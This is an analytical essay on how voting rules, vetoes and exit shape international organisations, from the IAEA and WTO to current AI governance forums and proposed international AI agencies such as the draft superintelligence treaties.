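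The ban on nuclear weapons shows the weakness of a rule based on numbers alone. It entered into force within four years, but no state with nuclear weapons has joined, and it doesn't bind them. The Chemical Weapons Convention worked better under a similar rule. Hungary's ratification in October 1996 started a 180-day countdown, and the US Senate approved the treaty five days before it took effect. American supporters had argued that staying out would deprive the country of a say in the new organisation and expose its chemical companies to trade restrictions. Under the test ban's rule, the United States would have lost nothing by waiting, because the treaty could not have taken effect without it.

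Unless the treaty will have some effect without them, a numerical rule therefore gives reluctant states no reason to join. The chemical treaty restricted trade with outsiders, but the nuclear weapons ban gives its members no comparable way to pressure the states that have stayed out.

### Leaving the agency

A state that loses a vote and cannot block the result afterwards can still leave, as North Korea left the IAEA in 1994. The agency's Board had found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement in April 1993 and reported it to the Security Council, which asked it to cooperate but imposed no sanctions. On 10 June 1994 the Board suspended most of the agency's technical assistance to North Korea, and the country withdrew three days later.

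North Korea still had to accept inspections after leaving the IAEA, because that duty came from a separate treaty, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). That October, after talks with the United States, North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme under IAEA monitoring in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of new reactors. It expelled the inspectors in December 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the NPT the following month. The Board reported the case to the Security Council again in February 2003, but the Council did not impose sanctions until 2006, the year of North Korea's first nuclear test.

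North Korea probably gained less by leaving the IAEA in 1994 than by threatening to leave the NPT the year before. The threat was useful because North Korea could still take it back. It announced its withdrawal from the treaty in March 1993, then suspended the withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect, after the United States agreed to talk.

Iran may be using the same method. Days after the Board's referral in September 2026, lawmakers submitted a bill to leave the NPT, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026) reported that by 23 November parliament had several such bills ready and was waiting for the country's leaders to decide. A member can leave the NPT by giving three months' notice and stating the "extraordinary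 events" behind its decision, and the other members cannot block the withdrawal. They could ask the Security Council to act, but Russia and China could veto that too.

### Withholding money

A large contributor can put pressure on an organisation without leaving it for good. In September 1982 the IAEA's General Conference rejected the credentials of Israel's delegation by 41 votes to 39, a year after Israel had bombed a reactor in Iraq. The American delegation walked out, and the United States stopped taking part in the agency's work and paying its contributions. It returned within months, after the agency confirmed that Israel was still a full member. The majority could have refused to back down, but the agency would have risked losing the American contributions, which made up about a quarter of its budget.

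Money had less effect at UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. In 2011 its members admitted Palestine by 107 votes to 14, with 52 abstentions. American law required the government to stop its payments, which made up 22 per cent of the agency's budget. UNESCO cut its spending but did not reverse the decision, and Palestine is still a member. The United States lost its vote in 2013 because of its arrears and left at the end of 2018. It rejoined in 2023, partly because officials thought its absence had helped China shape the agency's work on subjects such as AI. In July 2025 it announced it would leave again at the end of 2026, and once more gave Palestine's admission as one of its reasons.

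The two cases differ partly in what the majority would have had to give up. The IAEA could satisfy the United States by confirming that Israel was still a member even though its delegation had been rejected. UNESCO would have had to expel a member that most of the others had just voted to admit.

American withdrawals have since become much more common. President Trump ordered the country to leave the WHO on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the exit took effect a year later. The WHO cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth. In January 2026 Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 more international bodies and agreements, including the UN climate convention.

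Few of these departures followed a lost vote. Trump complained mainly about the WHO's handling of the Covid-19 pandemic and the size of the American contribution, and described the 66 bodies as contrary to American interests. The United States chose to leave the climate convention even though the practice of consensus there let it block almost any decision. It has stayed in the ITU, where it has no veto.

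## What studies find about the effects of voting rules

Single cases cannot show how much voting rules usually matter. For example, the United States is leaving UNESCO, where it lost a vote, but it has also ordered its withdrawal from the climate convention, where it could block almost anything. Political scientists have therefore classified and compared the rules of hundreds of organisations. They have learned a good deal about which organisations adopt which rules, but much less about the rules' effects.

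### Which organisations adopt which rule

Blake and Payton found that majority voting was the most common rule among their 266 organisations. They also estimated how likely a new organisation was to adopt each rule, given its size and subject. The chance of unanimity was about 50 per cent with five founding members, about 25 per cent with 15, and close to zero with more than 40. With more than 40 founders, the chance of majority voting exceeded 90 per cent. These figures apply to organisations with none of the features in the table, since those features made unanimity or weighted voting more likely.

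| Feature of the new organisation | Rule it made more likely | Rise in probability, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Bank or fund | Weighted voting | 76 |
| International security | Unanimity | 48 |
| Other economic work | Unanimity | 36 |
| Trade in a single commodity | Weighted voting | 30 |
| A major power among the founders | Weighted voting | 8 |

Blake and Payton argue that governments want a veto where their survival or their voters' incomes are at stake, but find it unworkable in a large group. A bank cannot lend without large contributors, so they can demand extra votes as a condition of joining.

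The dataset records only the rule each organisation had when it was founded, so it misses habits that develop later. Gould (2016), in *Decision-Making in International Organizations*, coded 219 organisations and found a widespread and abrupt increase in the use of consensus. Gould argues that this made decisions more opaque.

A written voting rule can matter even when nobody votes. Payton, in separate work on consensus, argues that governments bargain in "the shadow of the vote". On the IMF's Executive Board, for example, consensus usually means that directors with enough weighted votes already agree, so a small borrower that objects knows it would lose a vote. In the WTO, a small country can stop a decision by objecting, because members refuse to vote.

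### Whether majority voting produces more decisions

The broadest test of how voting rules affect output is *Decision-making in international organizations* (Sommerer, Squatrito and colleagues, 2021). It covers 30 organisations, half global and half regional, from 1980 to 2011, and counts the decisions that each one's main body adopted every year. To measure how far each organisation had replaced national vetoes with majority or weighted voting, it uses scores from an existing dataset, Measuring International Authority.

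Sommerer and colleagues compared each organisation's output with its own past output, because a direct comparison between organisations would mostly reflect the size of their workloads. The European Union, for example, adopts hundreds of decisions a year, while the International Whaling Commission adopts only about a dozen. They used one index for output relative to the previous three years and another for output relative to all earlier years.

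More majority voting was associated with more decisions on the long-term index. When the voting score rose from 0.12 to 0.37, roughly from the bottom quarter of the sample to the top quarter, the index tended to rise by 0.14. For scale, the EU extended majority voting in 2009, and its index rose by 0.04, or about 120 decisions, between 2010 and 2011.

In the short term, output rose when members extended majority voting in a body that already used it widely, as the African Union did in 2004, but fell when they introduced some majority voting into a body dominated by consensus, as the Arab Maghreb Union did in 1991. The estimated turning point was a voting score of about 0.36, which only about a quarter of the sample exceeded.

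Majority voting also raised output more in organisations that let companies, campaign groups and scientific experts take part. By the study's estimates, the same rise from 0.12 to 0.37 added about 0.06 to the long-term index where outsiders had little access and 0.22 where they had a lot. Sommerer and colleagues reason that outsiders bring information and expertise, but a single state with a veto can block whatever they contribute.

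The main result is somewhat fragile. It loses statistical significance if the analysis stops adjusting for events that affect all organisations in the same year, or for lasting differences between organisations. Both adjustments are sensible, so this does not refute the finding, but it is a reason for caution. The count also does not measure whether a decision was important or whether governments carried it out. Majority rules do not guarantee a decision either. The IMO, for example, put off its vote on shipping emissions.

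Panke, Polat and Hohlstein (2022), in *Who performs better?*, used a survey to measure how well 49 organisations are thought to solve problems and how legitimate their decisions seem. Organisations with autonomous secretariats had a better reputation for solving problems. Regional organisations and those that gave outsiders access to decision-making scored higher on legitimacy. Organisations whose diplomats made a practice of deliberating scored higher on both.

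The finding on secretariats contrasts with that of Sommerer and colleagues, who counted decisions and found that output fell when states gave more authority to international officials and courts. Both findings could be right if a strong secretariat settles matters that would otherwise need a decision by governments, but they looked for this effect and did not find it. The two studies also measure different things. A survey can show which organisations people trust, and that trust may affect whether governments cooperate. But people may rate an organisation highly because it is well known or because their own government usually gets its way there.

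### Why comparisons can mislead

Governments choose voting rules to suit the problem, so organisations with different rules also differ in how hard their work is. Suppose two organisations each consider 100 proposals, and easy proposals pass 80 per cent of the time and hard ones 20 per cent, whatever the voting rule. The first votes by majority and considers 80 easy proposals and 20 hard ones, so it passes 68. The second requires unanimity and considers 20 easy and 80 hard, so it passes 32. A researcher who compared the totals would conclude that majority voting more than doubles output, even though the voting rule had no effect.

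Blake and Payton's figures suggest that this problem is real, because security organisations are much more likely to require unanimity and security is a hard subject to agree on. Group size would bias the comparison the other way, because large groups find it harder to agree and tend to choose majority voting, which would make majority voting look worse than it is. Hooghe and Marks (2014), in *Delegation and pooling*, also attribute the choice to keep or give up the veto to the size of the membership and to how governments expect decisions to affect their standing at home. The direction of the overall bias is therefore unclear.

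Sommerer and colleagues compared each organisation with its own past, which rules out the effects of fixed differences between organisations but not of other changes that coincide with a change in the voting rule. More than two thirds of the reforms in their data altered at least two of three things at once (voting, the authority of officials and courts, and access for outsiders), and more than half altered all three. Governments may also extend majority voting just when they have begun to agree, in which case output would have risen anyway. The researchers adjust for this using how similarly members vote in the UN General Assembly, but that is a rough guide to whether they agree about fisheries or tariffs.

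Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans found that international organisations created between 1945 and 2014 were more likely to have clauses allowing members to leave if their decisions did not need unanimity. They interpret these clauses as a way to protect weak states from later policy changes. If outvoted members of such organisations mostly comply, one reason may be that the governments least willing to comply have already left.

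The clearest evidence that a voting rule changed an outcome comes from texts that states considered twice. States failed to reach consensus on the nuclear test ban and the Arms Trade Treaty, but the General Assembly adopted each text by a large majority a few days or weeks later. The subjects were just as difficult the second time, so these cases show that the rule can determine whether a text is adopted. They don't show whether its opponents will then comply with it.

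### When an outvoted state complies

*Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, by Maggi and Morelli, models whether governments comply with the votes they take. Members of an organization repeatedly decide whether to take a joint action, such as raising a common tariff, that works only if all of them take part. Each government knows privately whether it would gain or lose from the action. They vote, and then each chooses whether to do what the vote requires. If one refuses, the action fails and the members never cooperate again.

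Suppose there are three states, each equally likely to support or oppose any proposal. A state gains 6 from an action it supports and loses 5 from one it opposes. Of the eight equally likely patterns of opinion, one has all three states in support, for a total gain of 18, and three have exactly two in support, for a total gain of 6 + 6 − 5 = 7 each.

Under unanimity, only the first pattern leads to action, so each state gains an average of 18 ÷ 8 ÷ 3 = 0.75 per decision. If two votes are enough, the other three patterns also lead to action, and the average rises to (18 + 3 × 7) ÷ 8 ÷ 3 = 1.625. Majority voting is therefore worth more than twice as much to every state, if outvoted states comply.

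An outvoted state can avoid its loss of 5 by refusing, but then it gives up all future gains. Their value today depends on the weight δ (delta) the state gives to the next decision relative to the current one. If the average gain per decision is *V*, future cooperation is worth δ*V* + δ²*V* + δ³*V* + …, or δ*V* ÷ (1 − δ). The state complies if this is at least as large as the loss.

| Weight on the next decision (δ) | Value of future cooperation | Loss avoided by refusing | Does the outvoted state comply? |
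|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2.4 | 5 | No |
| 0.75 | 4.9 | 5 | No, narrowly |
| 0.80 | 6.5 | 5 | Yes |
| 0.90 | 14.6 | 5 | Yes |

If the three states give future decisions a weight below about 0.755, they cannot sustain majority voting, and unanimity is the best rule left to them. They can sustain unanimity at any weight, because it never requires a state to act against its own interest. The weight is higher when governments are patient and expect to stay in office, and when the organisation makes decisions often.

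In this model, only unanimity removes the temptation to refuse a decision, and a threshold between the best majority and unanimity does not help. An outvoted state loses just as much on a given proposal under a two-thirds rule as under a simple majority. If the simple majority was the better rule, the state can also expect less from future decisions after a move to two thirds.

Maggi and Morelli draw three further conclusions:

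- Majority voting is easier to sustain when members tend to agree. If the three states shared the same view on half of all proposals and were otherwise as before, the average gain would rise to about 2.3 and a weight of about 0.68 would be enough.
- An organisation may need unanimity for sensitive subjects and majority voting for technical ones. At a weight of 0.80, a state would accept a loss of 5 but not a rare loss of 8.
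- Payments to outvoted states make majority voting easier to sustain, but not if governments care too little about the future, because the winners would then refuse to pay.

The IAEA's Board finds states in breach by majority vote, which is consistent with the second conclusion because the finding doesn't require Russia or China to do anything. Sanctions do, but both countries can veto those in the Security Council. The model fits decisions that outvoted governments must carry out themselves, and is less informative about those that a secretariat can carry out, such as the OPCW's investigations in Syria.

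The model's prediction that organisations with unanimity will be smaller agrees with Blake and Payton's data. There is less support for its prediction that an organisation may switch from unanimity to majority voting as it grows, but never the other way. The WTO's predecessor had majority voting in its treaty but moved to consensus in practice, and Gould's data show that consensus has spread widely.

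The assumption that no state knows which side it will be on may explain part of this. If one of the three states supported only one proposal in five, while the others still supported half, it would lose an average of 0.1 per decision under majority voting. It would have no future gains to protect, so it would not comply however patient it was. A government that expects to keep losing therefore has good reason to insist on consensus or stay out.

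The model also leaves out bargaining, because members vote yes or no on a fixed proposal. In *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, Miettinen and Vanberg (2023) let each player declare in advance that it will reject any offer below a certain level. They find that under unanimity a wasteful outcome is always possible, while an efficient one is possible only if the group is small enough and the declarations are likely enough to bind. A large organisation that requires unanimity may therefore reach few agreements, even if the rule solves the problem of compliance.

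Maggi and Morelli also consider actions that can work without everyone. When governments care too little about the future to sustain majority voting, the best outcome for such actions is that the willing governments go ahead without the rest, provided there are enough of them. Some WTO members did much the same when they brought their e-commerce agreement into effect among themselves.

### Whether consensus hides the use of power

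The model treats members as equals, but trading nations differ in power. *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (Steinberg, 2002) argues that consensus in trade talks let the strongest governments get their way while every government kept its formal right to object. In Steinberg's account, when governments rely on the legal right to object, each must gain something, so the results are roughly balanced. When they use power from outside the rules, such as control over access to a large market, the results are lopsided and some countries may end up worse off.

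According to Steinberg, governments launched rounds of trade talks through law-based bargaining, in which countries had equal standing, and closed them through power-based bargaining. In the early stage, objections showed the United States and the European Community what other countries would accept, and the two then dominated the drafting of the agenda. Steinberg calls the system "organized hypocrisy" because formal equality made unequal results easier to accept.

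The end of the Uruguay Round, the talks that created the WTO, shows how this could work. In 1990 American negotiators devised a plan that some of them called "the power play", and the European Community agreed to back it. All the new agreements, including those on services and patents that many developing countries had resisted, would form one package binding on every WTO member. The United States and the Community would then withdraw from their commitments under the old trade agreement, which would free them to raise tariffs against countries that stayed out. A developing country could still refuse the package, but it would lose its guaranteed access to American and European markets.

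The main reply is that weaker countries learned to form coalitions. Patel (2007) points to the developing countries that won changes on patents and public health at the Doha conference in 2001, and to the rise of two large groups, the G-20 and the G-90, at Cancún in 2003. *Developing Country Coalitions at the WTO* (2007) is more cautious. Developing countries made up three quarters of the membership, but some had little or no voice unless they allied with others.

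More recent disputes also count against a simple version of Steinberg's argument. Van den Bossche, in *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making*, lists Pakistan, Bangladesh, Brazil and Indonesia among those that did not support adding the e-commerce agreement to the WTO's rules. None of them has the market power of the United States or the European Union. The Doha Round has also never produced a final package like the one that closed the Uruguay Round, so the largest traders may no longer be able to force one through.

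Much of Steinberg's argument still holds despite these replies, because a country needs less power to block a text than to write one. Brazil could end the moratorium on digital duties but could not get its own version adopted.

Pauwelyn (2026), in *A framework for WTO reform*, offers a different explanation for why governments kept consensus. The original trade agreement had majority voting, but its rules were flexible and it had no binding way to settle disputes, so an outvoted government could often avoid the consequences. As the rules became harder to escape, governments wanted more control over their content. If Pauwelyn is right, members that want to weaken the veto may have to make the rules easier to escape. The findings of Daßler and colleagues on exit clauses suggest that many founders have accepted easier exit in return for a weaker veto.

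## How governments decide in the AI forums that exist now

Most international forums on AI impose so few obligations that governments hardly need a veto or an exit clause. The United Nations has a panel of scientists that writes reports and a yearly meeting to discuss them, and China has set up an organisation to promote cooperation. Two other efforts are more demanding. The Council of Europe has written a convention that creates legal duties, and governments have argued since 2014 about whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons.

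### The vote on the UN's scientific panel

On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed, without a vote, to create two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses research on AI's opportunities and risks. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together with companies, researchers and campaign groups. Under the founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Secretary-General recommends 40 experts for the panel, and the Assembly appoints them for three years. They serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality.

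When the list of experts reached the Assembly on 12 February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote. Its delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The Assembly appointed the experts by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay joining the United States in voting no and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that American allies in Europe and Asia voted yes, as did Russia and China.

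Even if the 72 members that took no part and the two that abstained had all voted no, the list would have passed by 117 to 76, though it would have fallen 12 votes short of two thirds. Under a consensus rule, the United States could have left the panel without members, as it has done with the WTO's Appellate Body.

The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so governments could not vote against individual experts. Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert nominated by Russia, citing close links to Russian state institutions. It therefore abstained on the whole list of 40. The American vote did not affect the two Americans on the list, because members don't represent their governments.

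### How the panel agrees on its reports

The resolution that founded the UN's AI panel gives it no rule for settling disagreements. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the negotiations, explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on detailed operating principles and settled for a vague text. The bloc wanted governments to have some say in how the panel was run, but richer countries opposed any channel for political influence.

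In the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), by contrast, all member governments meet to set the procedures, and they approve the summary of each report line by line. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) had proposed a model for AI between these two, in which an advisory council would approve each report by consensus if possible and by a two-thirds majority if necessary. The resolution includes no such council, and according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the panel's findings need no UN review or approval.

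The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its first report in July. The report represents a "broad consensus" of the panel's members, but no member is expected to endorse every point. This is a looser meaning of consensus than the one diplomats use, because an expert can disagree with a passage without stopping the report. Governments have no formal way to stop it.

UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026) records the panel's co-chairs, the journalist Maria Ressa and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, telling the General Assembly how the panel wrote its report. Seven working groups drafted the text, and every panel member could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. An editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, handled urgent decisions. Ressa said national differences had caused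 little trouble, but that "consensus has a cost" because 40 scientists who must agree move towards the centre. She called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Her account suggests that doubters could weaken the wording even though they had no written right to block it.

*UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the panel for not explaining what counts as consensus or how it treats minority views. It calls on the panel to publish both rules and to set out competing positions where experts disagree. In February, the British delegate had similarly asked the new members to agree on how they would manage differences of opinion and to make the procedure public.

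Bengio also chairs an earlier scientific report on AI safety, which grew out of the first AI summit and has a rule for settling disagreements. Under the UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety principles and procedures*, the chair seeks consensus among the expert advisers and makes the final decision if they cannot reach it. This prevents deadlock but makes the report depend heavily on one person's judgement. A published rule for recording dissent would suit the UN panel better, because the panel's mandate is to document scientific disagreement as well as agreement.

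Letting governments approve the AI panel's reports, as they do the IPCC's, would have a larger drawback. Oweke puts the IPCC's reporting cycle at six to seven years and notes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more political. The AI panel has to report every year. But because the panel is independent, no government has approved its findings, so a government that dislikes them can dismiss them more easily than a summary its own delegates approved.

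### Why the Dialogue ends in a summary

Governments don't have to reach agreement at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance because they have no text to adopt. For each session, the President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, one from a developing country and one from a developed one, who write a summary in their own names. Delegations can disagree with the summary but can't block it.

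The first session of the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that the co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, described "areas of convergence" such as protecting children and narrowing the gap between countries in access to AI. The United States sent working-level officials, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), although it had objected to the Dialogue five months earlier.

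Some negotiators wanted the Dialogues to feed into a further resolution on AI governance, and a June 2025 draft of the UN General Assembly's resolution provided for one. The final version calls only for the co-chairs of the second session, due in New York in May 2027, to consult governments "to agree on common understandings" about priorities. Those consultations will produce the first text that a dissatisfied government can delay.

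The Assembly may then decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue. Participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarize noted that the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session. It could therefore end because nobody renewed it, as with the WTO's judges. But the Assembly can renew it by vote, so the United States would need many more allies than it had in February 2026 to block renewal. Donors also have influence, because the resolution relies on existing UN resources and voluntary contributions. Germany, Japan, Spain and a private fund paid for the panel's early work, and Bengio has asked governments to fund more in-person meetings.

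### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The convention requires governments to make sure the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Canada, Israel, Japan and the United States helped draft it and have signed it, as has the European Union.

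The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe members. Unlike the nuclear test ban treaty, it does not require ratification by particular states, so no single state can keep it out of force. Ratifications by four non-member countries and the European Union would not be enough, because the EU is not a member either.

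A state has more power to block decisions once it has joined. The Conference of the Parties can discuss how to apply the convention and make recommendations. It must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus within a year of the convention's entry into force, so one party could refuse to agree until the rules include a voting rule it likes. An amendment needs approval from the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers and then acceptance by every party. The parties must also agree unanimously before the Committee can invite a country that took no part in the drafting, such as China or India, to join.

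These vetoes protect obligations that are already mild. The convention does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Each party must address the risks from private companies, but it can do so by applying the convention's principles to them directly or by other measures. Parties report to the Conference on what they have done, but the Conference cannot punish a party that does too little.

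### China's new organisation

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. Fudan University (2026) records seven more signatures on 31 July. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, adds Dominica and lists 37 members. They include Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Russia and South Africa, but not the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, India or any EU country.

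The agreement creates a Council that takes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The announcement by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), calls the signatories founding members but gives no voting rule or effective date. SESEC reported that the organisation was still settling its leadership and governance.

RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists the organisation's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. SESEC also lists training and help matching countries that need AI with suppliers. None of these functions involves inspecting members or restricting what they build.

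China is likely to have influence beyond its vote under any decision rule. The UN panel found that companies in the United States and China develop almost all leading general-purpose models, so most members would depend on China for the technology the organisation is meant to share. If the Council decided by majority, the other 36 members could outvote China, but they could not make it supply models or computing power on terms it had rejected.

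### Autonomous weapons: consensus in Geneva, votes in New York

Neither the UN panel nor the Dialogue may address military AI. The panel interprets this strictly, and its report excludes even the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies when that use falls in the military domain. Governments use a separate treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, to discuss weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Its members meet in Geneva and decide by consensus.

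At the treaty's review conference in December 2021, many governments wanted to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons, but Russia, the United States and others were opposed, so the conference agreed only to continue discussions. In March 2022 Russia stopped the expert group from adopting its agenda, and delegates talked informally instead. In 2023 the members told the group to formulate "by consensus" the elements of a possible instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. The group was to report to the next review conference, in November 2026, where one objection could again prevent negotiations.

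Supporters of new rules have also gone to the General Assembly, where they can call a vote.

| Resolution on autonomous weapons | Yes | No | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |

Russia voted no each time, and the United States did too in 2025. The six opponents that year cast under 4 per cent of the yes and no votes. They could not stop the resolution, but the resolution did not oblige them to change any weapon or even to negotiate.

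The majority could in principle adopt a treaty in the Assembly or negotiate one elsewhere, as governments did with anti-personnel landmines in 1997 after the Geneva process produced only partial limits. More than 150 countries joined the landmine treaty, but China, Russia and the United States stayed out. Defenders of the Geneva talks argue that rules on autonomous weapons would achieve little without the main military powers. That is a good reason to seek their agreement but, as with India and the test ban, a weaker reason to let them block rules that would bind only other countries.

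### Summits where governments choose whether to sign

The AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in the United Kingdom in 2023 have no members or voting rule. The host negotiates a declaration, and governments decide whether to sign it. At Paris in February 2025, the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign a declaration that about 60 other participants supported. Their refusal did not block the declaration, which did not legally bind those that signed.

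American initiatives use the same method. Pax Silica, the State Department's group on supply chains for chips, minerals and AI, has a non-binding declaration. Tanner and colleagues report that ten new partners joined in June 2026, bringing the total to 24 signatories. The United States and 34 other countries backed a separate statement on economic opportunities from AI. An organiser can keep such a text unchanged by inviting only governments likely to accept it.

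### Whether weak powers make agreement easy

| Forum | How it reaches a result | What it can require of states | What one objector can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Broad consensus among experts | Nothing | Dispute the findings |
| UN Dialogue | Co-chairs write a summary | Nothing | Record its disagreement |
| Council of Europe convention | Unanimous acceptance of amendments | General duties, with defence excluded | Block an amendment or stay out |
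| WAICO | Council decision, with no voting rule announced | No power over members announced | Stay out |
| Geneva weapons talks | Consensus | Nothing unless they produce a treaty | Block the text |
| General Assembly on autonomous weapons | Majority vote | Nothing | Vote no |
| AI summits | Voluntary signature | Nothing | Decline to sign |

Governments agree on AI in these forums partly because the forums have little power. Governments have little to lose from a summary or a scientific report, and the ITU's members agreed on AI training and standards for much the same reason. In the consultations before the Geneva Dialogue, only governments ranked building countries' capacity to use AI as the top priority, while most other groups put safety first. Governments can support help with capacity more easily than a limit on what a country may develop.

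The United States voted against a panel that cannot require anything, because it saw the panel as a step towards UN control of a strategic technology. Governments may therefore resist a weak body if they expect it to become stronger. By contrast, negotiators finished the Council of Europe's binding convention in about two years, partly by leaving out defence and giving governments a choice over how to deal with companies. Whether governments accept an agreement seems to depend more on how much they would have to change than on whether it is legally binding.

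Governments also weakened some of these bodies in order to agree on them. The Assembly could create the UN panel without a vote in 2025 only after negotiators had excluded military uses and left the hardest procedural questions open. In the 117 to 2 vote that followed, one powerful state could not stop the others from appointing scientists. That vote is poor evidence that the same majority would vote to inspect data centres or limit the training of AI models, or that the United States and China would comply if it did.

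## Voting rules in proposals for an international AI agency

Researchers have proposed AI agencies with far greater powers than any existing forum. Some could forbid a company to train a model, inspect a data centre at a day's notice or order a government to give up its chips. The open questions listed by Wasil and colleagues include how such an agency would make key decisions and how it could balance global representation with the interests of the leading AI states. Several proposals specify a voting rule.

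China's WAICO has no comparable powers. The announcement of its founding did not mention a voting rule, but according to Magliveras (2026), two thirds of the members must attend a meeting and must exhaust every effort to reach consensus. If they fail, a decision needs two thirds of those present and voting, so China has no veto. If all 37 listed members take part in the organisation, 25 must attend, and 17 of those 25 could pass a decision. Any 13 members could block one, either by voting no at a full meeting or by staying away.

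### A council of 15 that votes by majority

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* comes from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book argues that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task, would kill everyone if companies built it with anything like present methods. The draft treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) to prevent this.

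Governments would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that make up training. *Summary* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites an estimate that by 2025 developers had already trained about 30 models with more than ten times this limit. Developers would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance, and ISIA could refuse or pause them.

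ISIA's Executive Council would have 15 members. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have designated seats, and the other ten members would be elected for two-year terms. Each member would have one vote, and none would have a veto. Ten members would make a quorum.

| Decision by the ISIA Council | Yes votes needed if all 15 vote | Yes votes needed if only ten attend and all vote |
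|---|---|---|
| Keep an emergency limit in force | 8 | 6 |
| Find a state in breach | 8 | 6 |
| Approve a challenge inspection | 8 | 8, or 6 on a looser reading |
| Appoint or recall the Director-General | 10 | 7 |

The inspection rule can be read two ways because one article requires "a majority" and another requires a majority of the Council, which suggests eight votes however many members attend. For changes to limits, the draft counts only members present and voting, so six votes are enough at a meeting of ten, and fewer if some members abstain. In theory, one yes vote could keep a limit in force if the other nine members abstained.

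The five permanent members could not vote down any of these decisions by themselves. The ten elected members are enough for a quorum and make up exactly two thirds of the Council, so they could even choose a Director-General whom all five opposed. But if one elected member joined the five, the six could stop every decision by staying away, because the Council would be one member short of a quorum. Defeating a simple-majority motion at a full meeting would take eight votes.

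A boycott would be especially effective against emergency limits. The Director-General can tighten a limit immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. The Council must first seek consensus for 24 hours and can then vote. This resembles the OPCW Conference's procedure, except that a simple majority is enough. If six members stayed away until the 30 days ran out, the old limit would return.

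Individual states could also block some decisions. A single no vote would defeat any amendment to the treaty, including a change to the voting rules. If the Council recommended an amendment, states that didn't respond would be counted as consenting, but a single rejection within 90 days would still stop it. A state under inspection would also have to approve the inspectors. It would have to open the site within 24 hours, and ISIA would keep lists of approved inspectors to avoid delays, but a government that had lost the vote could still object to particular inspectors.

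### A council of two with a veto each

In November 2025, four MIRI researchers published a similar text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Its Executive Council is very different and would initially consist of only the United States and China. Both would have to agree on every "proactive" decision; otherwise, nothing would change. A technical body would carry out the agreement from day to day, and each Council member could veto that body's decisions.

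The researchers give several reasons for this arrangement. No agreement could work without the two countries that lead in AI, and both will have an outsized say whatever its terms. Other powerful states will join only if it serves their security and economic interests, so under the draft they negotiate their own seats. Keeping the Council small makes the agreement easier to revise, because fewer governments have to consent. The technical body can act quickly, but neither government has to accept a decision it thinks endangers it. The researchers also want to make it hard to weaken the limits under short-term pressure or to impose misguided restrictions out of zeal.

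These aims conflict if the Council grows, because each new member would gain a veto. A Council of five would be more representative, but any one of the five governments could block a revision.

States outside the Council would have little say. The Council could invite some of them to its discussions, and any of them could recommend amendments, but an amendment would take effect once the Council's members agreed to it. A state that disliked an amendment could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. Scher and colleagues expect American and Chinese influence to bring in nearly all other countries, with sanctions if necessary.

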